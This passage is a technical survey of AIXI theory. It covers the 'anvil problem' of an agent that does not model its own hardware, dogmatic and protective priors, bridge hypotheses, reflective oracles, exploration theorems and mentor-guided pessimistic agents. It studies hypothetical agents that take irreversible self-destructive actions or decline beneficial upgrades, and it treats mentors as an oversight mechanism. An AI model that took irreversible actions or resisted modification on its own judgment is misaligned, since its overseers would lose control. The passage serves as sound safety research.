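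Wyeth concludes that π_off deals optimally with any action corruption that a program can compute. It is optimal only in the sense that AIXI is, on average under its prior. A version of the theorem holds for *any* deterministic policy that reconstructs its choices in this way, including one that drops the anvil at the first opportunity. The theorem guarantees that the agent faces a problem AIXI can represent, but not that AIXI solves it in time.

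### From a magnet to an anvil

Wyeth's argument that the agent will avoid anvils is informal, and it depends on what the engineers do before they give the agent powerful limbs.

1. They let the agent gather data about the outside world, so that it learns a good deal of physics.
2. They interfere with its hardware in harmless ways. The agent can see its own movements, and finds that they sometimes differ from the ones it chose.
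3. The interference follows the laws of physics, which the agent already knows. Environments of the form μ_f gain weight, with μ describing the physics of the room and f the physics of the chip. Once a program contains μ, it needs few extra bits for f.
4. The same physics implies that crushing the chip would corrupt the agent's actions permanently, possibly with zero reward forever. The agent therefore prefers to leave the anvil alone.

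The agent learns that damage to the chip stops its choices from taking effect, but it never believes that its choices depend on the chip. *Anvil Problem* records the suggestion that a careful redefinition of this kind may fix the problem in practice.

The agent might also learn enough physics to conclude that its choices have no effect, since the chip produces the robot's movements whether or not anyone interferes with it. It would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. Wyeth expects the evidence to count against this conclusion. AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, but the reconstruction gives them exactly, so hypotheses on which the choices matter will predict better while the hardware works normally.

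Wyeth has proved that the values are equal but only expects the rest to hold, and says that this expectation is well founded only for a very good approximation of AIXI. A rougher approximation that later received more computing power might mistake its own past errors for corruption. The method also needs an intact memory of percepts, and not all damage is action corruption. Bensinger had raised the memory problem as an objection to Xia's experiments, noting that an agent learns little from tampering that it is made to forget. Xia's answer was to punish the agent before its tampering went that far.

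Wyeth also considered a more radical change, in which the agent drops its record of inner choices and predicts its visible actions along with everything else. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, describes a similar agent called Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Wyeth and Hutter later examined a version of the idea, which they call joint AIXI, after Wyeth failed to find a solid formal proof that a dualistic agent cannot work inside its own world. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment whose reward copies the last action. But Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself.

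### How many lessons does the agent need?

The prior decides how quickly "damage to this hardware corrupts my actions" becomes the leading explanation. Suppose it competes with a list that records each kind of tampering separately and predicts nothing about anvils. Let the general rule cost 30 bits, and let each new demonstration add five bits to the list. After n demonstrations, the odds in favour of the rule are

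2^(5n − 30).

If anvils are fatal under the rule and harmless under the list, the probability of "fatal" is about 3% after five demonstrations, 50% after six and 97% after seven. The agent refrains when this probability exceeds 4/9, so six demonstrations are enough. If the rule took 300 bits to encode on the reference machine, the engineers would need 60 demonstrations, so they can make up for a mediocre prior by giving more demonstrations.

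More safe demonstrations don't help against a hypothesis that agrees with the rule about all of them. Bensinger describes one when he compares AIXI to people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete damage sets it free. An agent could likewise believe that magnets corrupt its actions and that an anvil would release it. Harmless tampering doesn't change the prior odds between this belief and the general rule. If the exception takes three extra bits to encode, the rule gets 8/9 of their combined weight and the agent is safe. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* expected something like this, arguing that a Solomonoff inductor should judge such beliefs far better than people do. On an unsuitable reference machine, however, the hypothesis with the exception could be the shorter one.

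Spare machines would let engineers demonstrate real destruction. Another reader imagined one AIXI agent that runs on several machines in different cities and shares their data. When one machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. A critic asked why the agent would care, and the reader answered that no sensible agent would mind losing machines if the losses didn't reduce its reward. After several such losses, a hypothesis that destruction brings freedom has to specify that only destroying the *last* machine does so, which should take extra bits on an ordinary reference machine.

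### Can a learning phase repair a bad prior?

In the 2015 forum discussion of dogmatic priors, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a "pure learning" phase to give different universal priors time to converge. During this phase, an operator would override the agent's controls and force it to try actions it would never choose. Kosoy had earlier proposed a similar division of the agent's life. While the agent was less capable than a human, it would learn under guarantees that don't depend on a prior. It would switch to maximizing expected reward only after that.

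The dogmatic prior gives weight to the hypothesis that the agent will see blank screens and get zero reward if it leaves a policy π. Forced actions work well against this hypothesis. If the operator forces the agent off π once and the next screen is not blank, the hypothesis's weight falls to zero.

This remedy requires an agent that treats the forced action as its own, which Wyeth's π_off does not do. It reconstructs a history in which it chose to follow π but its arm did something else. The threat doesn't cover that case, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The two definitions imply that an agent built to learn from tampering cannot learn from forced exploration in the way Kosoy intended.

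Wei Dai raised a more general objection by asking how the operator would know that the agent had explored enough. Dai imagined a prior that gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training phase can rule out that world, because the operator cannot blow up the sun to test it.

The same problem arises with dropping an anvil on the agent's only computer if the prior favours a world that gives full reward forever once the anvil lands. The operator can force the agent to do everything except drop the anvil, but nothing the agent observes from those actions will be evidence against the predicted reward.

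Dai concluded that a learning phase adds little in most cases. An agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced to, and an agent with a bad one may keep a disastrous belief however long it trains. The phase would help if the prior had flaws that training reliably repairs, but nobody had yet proposed such a prior.

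## The view that the fault lies in the hypotheses and not in their weights

A better prior or better training can change the weights of AIXI's hypotheses, but it can't add a hypothesis that the class lacks. Bensinger and Yudkowsky think the class lacks the hypothesis that matters here, which is that a particular machine in the world computes AIXI's choices. Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint about AIXItl. *Embedded Agency* likewise holds that a real agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change. If they are right, a protective prior can at best hide the fault.

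### What the class leaves out

One reason for the gap is that no environment in the class contains an exact copy of AIXI. Bensinger concludes that no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that it exists. AIXItl is computable, but it takes too many steps to belong to its own class. It considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision, while it needs roughly t · 2^l steps itself. If l is 1,000, that is more than 10^300 times the limit t.

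Xia, AIXI's defender in *The Problem with AIXI*, answers that a small program can encode generalizations about larger ones, as a brain can think about a galaxy. One of the anonymous AIXI specialists who read Bensinger's drafts also expected AIXI to develop better and better approximations of itself. This seems a good answer for anvils, because a rough model of a computer is enough to predict what an anvil does to it.

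AIXI's planning is harder to get around, because it leaves every future choice to AIXI whatever happens to its hardware. Cyan, who had long doubted that there was a gap, found it by imagining a program that simulates AIXI's robot down to the wiring. The simulation runs forward until it produces the next percept. The action AIXI is considering, not the simulated processor, then sets the voltage on the simulated output wire. If a laser cuts the simulated computer in half, the wire can still carry AIXI's choices.

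How much this matters depends on where the program feeds AIXI's choice into the simulated world. The program specifies this with a *write-in rule*, just as it uses a read-out rule to select AIXI's percepts. If the write-in rule puts the choice on the wire to the robot's arm, crushing the processor has no effect on the arm. If it puts the choice in a memory cell on the processor, an anvil that crushes the processor also destroys the cell, and the choice no longer reaches the arm. This second program correctly predicts that the arm will stop responding, even though neither program makes the simulated processor work out the choice. Both programs are in the hypothesis class, and their relative weight depends on the prior.

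Bensinger summarises the problem by saying that AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every *indexical* one, meaning a hypothesis about which thing in the world the agent is. V_V replied that some programs in the class obey AIXI for a while and then hand control of the robot to a subroutine called AGENT, so AIXI could work out that dropping an anvil on AGENT now would reduce its own later rewards. AGENT would have to be a computable approximation of AIXI, and V_V thought that AIXItl might need a copy of its own source code to recognise itself in such a program.

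### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposes changing how a hypothesis is linked to the agent's experience. In AIXI, the percept at step t is always whatever the environment program prints at step t. Bensinger calls this link a *bridge axiom* because no evidence can revise it. He would replace it with *bridge hypotheses*, which are guesses about which physical process in a world corresponds to the agent's own experiences and computations.

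The agent would then weigh pairs, each made up of a universe u and a bridge rule b. Bensinger gives no formula, but a simple version would start each pair with the weight

2^(−K(u) − K(b | u)),

where K(b | u) is the length of the shortest program that specifies b when u is already known. Suppose there are two computers in a room and the agent is unsure which one it is. If someone covers the camera on the left-hand computer and the agent's view goes dark, weight moves to the rule that identifies the agent with that computer.

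Bensinger expects this to help because his agent would look for the simplest lawful universe in which something like itself would come to have its data, whereas AIXI looks for the simplest program that would send it its percepts. In a lawful universe, an anvil crushes the agent's hardware as it crushes anything else, so the hypothesis needs no special instruction to end the agent's experiences.

The agent could also learn from others of its kind. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a person wondering what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to them. The person can study its effects on other people's brains and apply the results to their own. AIXI can predict what the drug does to those people, but it has no hypothesis in which AIXI itself is the same kind of thing as they are.

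AIXI's class already includes part of this proposal. For any universe u that a computer can simulate, the class contains the program that runs u and prints whatever the bridge rule b picks out. For predicting percepts, bridge hypotheses therefore only change the prior over environments that AIXI already considers. They favour programs that consist of a universe and a rule, and give no weight to crude regularities such as "the room looks as it did a moment ago". That would help an agent that knows little about its hardware, which is the case where the argument that death takes extra bits to describe is most convincing. AIXI's class does lack the other part of the proposal, which ties the agent's choices to a physical process.

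A reader doubted that even bridge hypotheses would change the agent's behaviour. An agent can learn that a magnifying glass turns its view upside down. The reader asked how a bridge hypothesis differs from one more such filter, and how a retina differs from reading glasses. One possible answer is that a filter affects only what the agent sees, while a bridge rule would also predict how damage changes what the agent decides. Bensinger has not written down such a rule. Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that the new prior would do better, and Bensinger calls this "a completely reasonable worry". He still expects something better than AIXI to be possible, because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads.

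Xia also argues that any such reasoner would presumably be computable, so it is already among AIXI's programs. If the reasoner predicts better than its rivals, AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger replies that simpler rivals will fit the past equally well, as with programs that predict death, so AIXI would have no grounds for trusting the right one. But this objection is about weights, as Bensinger himself says in the comments: where AIXI's hypothesis class includes experts who could advise it, the problem is that they probably won't get a reasonable prior probability.

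### Four kinds of damage

A missing hypothesis can affect what AIXI does only if its absence changes a prediction or a value. We can therefore test the complaint for a given kind of damage by checking whether some environment in the class matches the true situation in the percepts it predicts and the value it gives each plan.

If an anvil destroys the computer running AIXI, no further rewards follow, and AIXI's hypothesis class already contains environments in which this happens. AIXI's calculation still picks the best action at each later step, but in these environments every such action is worth zero, so death is worth zero too. Whether AIXI avoids the anvil therefore depends on how much weight it gives these environments.

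**Altered actions.** If a magnet near the chip sometimes turns "left" into "right", the corrupted environment from Wyeth's off-policy theorem matches the true situation exactly, provided a program can compute the interference. The anonymous specialist who defended teaching made the same point about sensors. A fault that swaps the colours in the camera's picture turns one computable environment into another. AIXI can't learn a fault that no program can compute, but according to the specialist no computable agent could either. The specialist suggested thinking of AIXI as a policy chosen once at the start, so that everything that later happens to the robot belongs to the environment.

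**Corrupted memory.** Suppose AIXI controls a robot that has seen which of two doors hides full reward. The robot can take a slow route to the doors, which is worth 0.9, or a shortcut past a magnet that will wipe its memory. AIXI plans to take the shortcut and then open the correct door, and it values this plan at 1. But the robot would reach the doors without knowing which to open, so the shortcut is worth only 0.5.

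An environment in which the magnet makes the arm open a door at random would correct the mistake, because the short cut is also worth 0.5 there. More generally, if a program can compute what the machine does after losing its memory, an environment can run that program and ignore AIXI's choices. No program can compute this for AIXI itself, so environments can only match its behaviour approximately. For AIXItl, an exactly matching environment exists, but it is too big for AIXItl to consider.

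The harder problem comes after the damage. Suppose that at step 50 the robot picks up a magnet, which changes its record of what it saw at step 5. That record now depends on an action taken 45 steps later. No choice of weights lets AIXI represent this dependence, because every environment in its class is chronological, meaning that what the agent observes can't depend on its later actions. If a photograph later contradicts the altered record, AIXI can suppose that the photograph is wrong or that its camera misreported at step 5. Blaming the camera may lead it to the truth about the room, but it will then clean its lens when it should be shielding its memory.

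Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's work on "space-time embedded intelligence" starts from the opposite assumption. In their most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, so its memory is as exposed as everything else on the tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that one with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

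Suppose a machine that approximates AIXI earns 0.5 per step because its chip is too slow to find the best plans. A faster chip would raise this to 0.8, or 0.75 after subtracting the reward lost by installing it. If the machine plans as AIXI does, it assumes that all its later choices will be the best possible, so it expects 0.8 with the old chip and declines the upgrade. AIXI itself would be right to decline, because it already has unlimited computing power.

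The hypothesis class contains an environment with the correct values, in which the old chip spoils many of the agent's choices and the new one spoils fewer. The machine could come to believe in this environment by finding that many of its past actions were poor, or by watching faster machines do better. It could not confirm the figure of 0.8 by simulating the new chip, because the old one is too slow. For upgrades, the fault lies partly in the class, partly in the weights and partly in the machine's limited ability to use either.

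Soares designed a game that AIXItl cannot win, whatever hypotheses it uses. A robot run by AIXItl can trade cargo worth $1 for cargo worth $100, but only if the first eight registers of its memory contain code that commits it to the trade. AIXItl controls only one output register, so it cannot put that code there, however long it trains. A reader suggested treating AIXItl's output as a program for the robot to run, after which the robot would restore AIXItl from a backup. This would give AIXItl different actions while leaving its hypotheses unchanged.

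### Could AIXI conclude that its choices have no effect?

So far the worry has been that AIXI cannot identify itself with its hardware. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano argues that it may learn so much about that hardware that it comes to doubt that its choices matter.

Christiano imagines an agent A that approximates AIXI inside an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. A has learned the physics of its universe, and specifying what passes along the two wires takes another 10,000 bits. Two models fit everything A observes. In Model 1, A's choices set the voltage on the output wire and physics determines everything else. In Model 2, physics determines everything, including what A's computer does, and the program ignores A's choices. Both predict the same percepts, because the computer's output always matches what A chose. But Model 2 doesn't have to specify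 where the choices enter the world. Christiano estimates that this makes it about 10,000 bits shorter, so it gets nearly all the weight.

Every action has the same value in Model 2. Wyeth replies that such a hypothesis should therefore drop out of the comparison, leaving Model 1 to determine A's choice. Christiano had anticipated this reply with Model 3, in which A's choices have no effect unless A outputs one particular string of 19 binary digits, which brings a large reward. If Model 3 takes 100 bits more to specify than Model 2, it is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1. A would try the string, find that nothing happened and move on to the next string.

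One commenter answered that for every model that rewards a string, another of about the same length punishes it, so the two should cancel out. But similar lengths are not enough, because Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by a factor of roughly 10^2,980. Models like Model 3 would have to cancel to nearly 3,000 decimal places before Model 1 could determine what A does. Even then, A would have no reason to protect its hardware, because in Model 1 its choices reach the output wire whatever state the computer is in.

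Wyeth also objects that Christiano has misread how AIXI treats actions. The environments take actions as input and don't have to explain them. As long as the robot does what AIXI chose, taking the action as given explains the robot's behaviour perfectly, and Wyeth considers this simpler than any physical explanation. However, although Model 1 doesn't have to compute the actions, it still has to specify where they enter the world, and this is the complexity that Christiano counts.

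Whether Model 2 keeps its lead over Model 1 depends on what is in the box. If the box holds AIXI itself, no program can simulate it exactly. Suppose the best version of Model 2 gives each of the robot's actual moves a probability of 99%, and the next percept always reveals the move. Model 2 then loses about 0.0145 bits per step to Model 1, and its lead of 10,000 bits is gone after about 690,000 steps. If the box holds a computable approximation of AIXI, some program can simulate it exactly, and Model 2 keeps its lead forever. Christiano notes that such an agent might still favour Model 1, because it can't run a full simulation of its own computer and can therefore check only a few of Model 2's predictions. But he doesn't expect this ignorance to last if the agent can watch its own hardware run.

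All three models are in the hypothesis class, so Christiano's argument doesn't show that the class is too small. A designer could choose a reference machine with a built-in instruction that sends the agent's choice down the output wire. Model 1 would then be about as short as Model 2, and Model 3 would be 100 bits longer than either. If the instruction fed the choice into the processor instead, the agent would also have a reason to protect the computer.

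### A class that contains the agent

Some researchers have widened the class. Soares himself did so with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, using a *reflective oracle*, a device that determines whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some number p, even if the program itself uses the oracle. This can create paradoxes. For example, a program could check with the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite, so neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the random answer.

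AIXI's new class consists of environments whose programs can consult the oracle. Reflective AIXI can itself be computed with the oracle, so an environment can contain a copy of it. This removes the computability reason for the gap. In the example with the two doors, some environment now runs reflective AIXI with its memory wiped, and gives the short cut exactly the right value. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They point out that some program can compute a suitable oracle in the limit, which gives reflective AIXI an approximation that improves the longer it runs. Its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power. No chip could make it think better, so it isn't clear how it would deal with improving itself.

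Reflective AIXI still needs a good prior. Suppose the old class gave "fatal" a probability of 1/3, and the designer adds hypotheses on which the computer produces the agent's choices and the anvil destroys it. If the new hypotheses have x times the total weight of the old ones, the probability of "fatal" becomes

p = (1/3 + x) / (1 + x).

This exceeds the threshold of 4/9 only if x is more than 1/5. If each new hypothesis needs ten more bits than the old one it competes with, x is likely to be closer to 1/1,000, and the agent drops the anvil as before.

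A dogmatic prior can also arise in the wider class. Leike and Hutter's construction requires an environment that copies the mixture until the agent deviates from a policy π and gives no reward after that. A program with access to the oracle can also implement such an environment, so the agent can be as sure as before that deviating from π will end its rewards.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

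Reflective AIXI still takes its own actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI instead predicts its actions and percepts together, using one universal mixture. Its hypotheses can therefore describe the agent's future actions, including random ones after an anvil hits the processor.

Predicting its own actions turns them into evidence. When joint AIXI considers an action a after a history h, the weight of each hypothesis ν is proportional to

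w_ν · ν(h a).

Weight shifts toward the hypotheses that gave the action a higher probability. Wyeth and Hutter note that this resembles *evidential decision theory*, which ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be.

This can make an agent less careful with anvils. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, with equal weight. Under one, the anvil is fatal and the agent has a 10% chance of dropping it. Under the other, the anvil is harmless and the chance is 50%. AIXI puts the probability of "fatal" at 1/2, so it values dropping the anvil at 0.45 and carrying on at 0.5, and it carries on. Joint AIXI treats dropping the anvil as evidence about which hypothesis is true. The odds of "fatal" fall to 1 to 5, dropping is worth 0.75, and the agent drops it. In effect, it reasons that it would be unlikely to drop the anvil if the anvil were dangerous. If the two chances were swapped,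 the odds would rise to 5 to 1 and dropping would be worth only 0.15. The prior now has to be right about how danger correlates with the agent's own behaviour, as well as about the danger itself.

Self-AIXI, which is also uncertain about its own policy, avoids the effect by assuming that the policy and the environment are independent. It can then learn about its policy from its actions, but not about the anvil. The same assumption also prevents the agent from learning about its surroundings by observing itself.

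Wyeth and Hutter's negative result about joint AIXI concerns prediction. They prove that its mixture can fail to learn an environment whose reward copies the last action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the rewards so far falls to zero, so the mixture never settles on that rule. Under AIXI's ordinary mixture, the same probability always stays above some positive number. No program can compute this sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because joint AIXI is not in its own class either and they know of no useful guarantee about what it will do.

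Solomonoff normalization repairs the failure for deterministic environments. The normalized mixture's probability for the next percept approaches 1 whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to hold in environments that involve chance, though the question is open. None of their theorems is about self-damage, and this one requires the percepts to continue forever, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has destroyed itself.

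A dogmatic threat also works against joint AIXI. Let ν copy the joint mixture, including its predictions of actions, until the agent takes an action that π doesn't recommend, and then send no more percepts. ν and the original mixture give that action the same probability, so considering it doesn't change the odds between them. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departing from π would destroy it. Normalization would remove this threat, but it would also remove any accurate warning about anvils that takes the same form.

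### Universes with the agent inside

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents assign weights to hypotheses called *universes*, each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings, and simpler universes start with more weight. The paper's class of universes includes all computable ones and has the *grain of truth* property, meaning it contains the universe the agent actually lives in. The agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions then converge to the true probabilities.

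These agents can draw the kind of inference that Bensinger wanted from the hallucinogen example. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight. If describing a machine from scratch takes 1,000 bits and adding a second of the same design takes 50, matching machines shorten the description by 950 bits. An agent that sees an anvil make the other machine act erratically therefore has good reason to expect that an anvil would do the same to it. The paper uses such similarities mainly to explain cooperation, such as when an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

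Convergence to the truth is a strong result, but as with AIXI it doesn't extend to actions the agent never takes. The paper also proves that, given a grain of truth, its agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe. Those beliefs can still be wrong about what dropping an anvil would do if the agent never drops one.

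A dogmatic prior relies on this gap, and self-prediction doesn't remove it. With the oracle, a program can compute the probability that the mixture gives to each of the agent's possible actions. A threatening universe can therefore copy those probabilities at every step and differ from the mixture only by giving zero reward once the agent has left π. The agent's own behaviour then never counts as evidence against the threat. With 99% of the weight on that universe, an agent that expects a reasonable reward from π will keep following π, and will correctly predict that it will never learn whether the threat is real.

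## How cautious the prior should make the agent

If a prior discourages an agent from testing its beliefs, the usual solution is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities proportional to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again.

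Thompson sampling works against a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in 100 comes from the ordinary mixture rather than the threatening environment. If the best policy for the drawn environment departs from the policy π, the agent leaves π, finds that the screen does not go blank, and never believes the threat again.

Unfortunately, it undoes a protective prior in the same way. In the anvil example, the forbidden-set prior with ε = 0.01 still gives about 0.66% of the weight to environments in which the anvil is harmless and dropping it is worth 0.9. Whenever the agent draws one of these, it drops the anvil. Leaving the anvil alone yields no evidence about whether it is harmless, so the chance of drawing such an environment stays the same. The chance that the agent has dropped the anvil is about 50% after 105 draws and about 96% after 500. AIXI with the same prior would never drop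 it.

### Trying everything

Theorists measure whether an agent explores enough by its *asymptotic optimality*. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions, both based on the gap between the best possible value from the agent's current situation and the value of its own policy from there. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

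The gap is measured from the agent's present position, so an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter thought this unfortunate but apparently unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

AIXI does not meet even the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that it did, but Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on, and the agent initially gives even odds to whether that step will ever come. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try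 at step 100, the agent assigns probability 102/103 to the step never coming. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent sticks with action 0.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem suggests that the agent is wise to stop exploring. They call an event, such as the agent's destruction, *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which following a computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with a probability above some fixed ε. The theorem assumes that the value of the agent's future in the true environment does not approach 1 (the *No Heaven Assumption*). Then, with probability 1, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. An agent that escapes destruction must therefore lose the ability to destroy itself, which they call being "incapacitated".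 They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives people the means to harm themselves.

For a single risky action in a recurring situation, the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the agent takes the action only three times in its life.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth time, then gives full reward forever.
3. The agent never reaches the fourth time, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second one, taking the action again would have been worth 1 every time the situation came up. The agent's own policy was worth less by a margin that never shrank to zero, so the agent was not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.
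4. The same argument works for any finite number, so the agent must take the action infinitely often. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 90 attempts is about 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

A second theorem extends the result to weakly optimal agents, for situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency. According to Cohen and colleagues, the conclusions also hold without the No Heaven Assumption for all existing asymptotically optimal agents, including the Thompson sampling agent.

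No prior can protect an asymptotically optimal agent, because such an agent must do well in *every* environment in the class, including the one where the fourth anvil leads to heaven, however little weight the prior gives that environment. A low weight can keep AIXI away from the anvil only because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

The theorem sets no deadline, and the agent may live in a world without anvils. But the theorem does imply that an agent can't be guaranteed to learn everything in a world where fatal actions remain available. One of its authors faced this problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal.

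### Is there a safe minimum of exploration?

Stuart Armstrong, the AI safety researcher who opened the 2015 forum discussion of dogmatic priors, hoped to find a compromise by working out the lowest exploration rate an agent needs. An agent that explores everything would find the right environment whatever language its prior is based on, but it will almost certainly kill itself first. AIXI with a dogmatic prior survives for a long time but keeps its false beliefs.

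Wei Dai replied that the right amount of exploration must depend on the prior. Suppose two physical theories, P1 and P2, fit every observation so far. An experiment could tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if P1 is true. Whether the agent should run it depends on how probable P1 is, which a minimum exploration rate does not take into account.

Armstrong answered that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory, but that it might be easier to find a rate that gives good results with ordinary priors than to ensure that ordinary priors lead to sensible exploration. Dai objected that a prior can make an agent explore more after one set of observations and less after another, which a single exploration rate cannot do. Armstrong accepted that the two would differ in practice, but thought a rate's effects would be easier for people to understand.

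Dai's argument is stronger where actions can be fatal. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot acts once a second, chooses at random once every 1,000 steps, and has 100 actions available, one of which would destroy it. It will last about 28 hours on average. Cutting the exploration rate to a tenth extends this to about 12 days, but also makes harmless experiments a tenth as frequent. If the designer knew which action was fatal, a prior could make the robot avoid it and experiment freely with the other 99. Armstrong's approach suits tasks without permanent damage, such as a video game that restarts after every loss.

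### Letting someone else explore

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. No method of exploration can guarantee a good result, so the agent needs information from its prior or from someone who already knows the answer.

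Cohen and colleagues take the second route with an agent called Mentee. It maximizes expected reward as AIXI does, but sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn a lot from the results. If Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and it doesn't put more and more weight on the distant future, the probability of handing over control goes to zero and its own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's.

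A mentor can correct a dogmatic prior without undoing a protective one. If the mentor departs from the policy π and the rewards continue, the agent stops believing that departures are fatal. A sensible mentor never drops an anvil on the agent's computer, so the agent remains afraid of doing that.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

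However, Mentee makes only exploration safe. The agent that gives "fatal" a probability of 1/3 drops the anvil because it expects more reward from doing so, not to explore. Mentee would do the same with those weights, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that bad generalization could destroy it while it is choosing its own actions.

Plaut and colleagues make the agent ask for help whenever its situation is too different from any it has met before. They measure its performance against a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that permanently damages itself gets no credit for doing as well as it can afterward. They prove that both the total shortfall and the number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some mistakes are permanent and no situation recurs exactly.

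If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the shortfall after T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is only slightly slower than T when n is large. For ten numbers and a million steps, this power is about 530,000. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that reflects danger. A picture of an anvil above a table may differ by only a few pixels from a picture of an anvil above the agent's computer. The designer has to build into this measure much of the knowledge that a good prior would otherwise contain.

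### Planning for the worst plausible world

Researchers had already defined an optimistic version of AIXI, which explores more because it plans for the best of several possible worlds. The anonymous specialist who defended teaching AIXI suggested a pessimistic version, which would plan for the worst of them. It might be very easy to control and still very capable, although someone would have to intervene a little to get it to do anything.

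Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out such an agent years later, with a mentor to do the pushing. The designer picks a number β between 0 and 1. At each step the agent lists its environments from the most to the least probable and keeps them until their total weight exceeds β. It then looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π, min over the environments ν that it kept, of V_ν(π),

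which means that it judges each policy by the worst result in any environment on its list.

The agent in the earlier example gives "fatal" a probability of 1/3. If β is 0.5, the harmless environment is enough to complete the list, so the agent drops the anvil. If β is 0.9, both environments are on the list. Dropping the anvil is then worth 0 in the worst case and carrying on is worth 0.5, so the agent carries on. AIXI carries on only if the probability of death is above 4/9, but the pessimistic agent does so whenever "fatal" is on the list. Even if the fatal environment takes ten extra bits to specify, which reduces its probability to about one in a thousand, a β of 0.9991 is enough to include it.

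To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn there. It hands over control if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.1, which it gets by standing still, the imagined mentor would earn 0.7, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The agent then asks for help 30% of the time. If its worst-case value is zero whatever it does, it always asks.

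Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of asking the mentor goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can do better, as in an example where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives only 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, consider a twin of the true environment that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. As with the forbidden-set prior, experience cannot count against the twin until E happens. But here nobody has to specify E, because the class already contains a twin for every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. If the twin is on the list, any action that causes E is worth zero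 in the worst case, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the twin's prior weight.

This guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, β must be 99.999999% to bring the bound down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight and its twins gain with it. If this raised w to one in 2,000, a β of 99.9995% would be enough. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is in the class and that the real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and the machine is safe from E only if the mentor avoids it too.

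Pessimism also helps when the prior favours a world where dropping the anvil brings full reward forever, a case the learning phase could not handle. The agent will not drop the anvil as long as doing so is fatal in at least one environment on its list.

### What the caution costs

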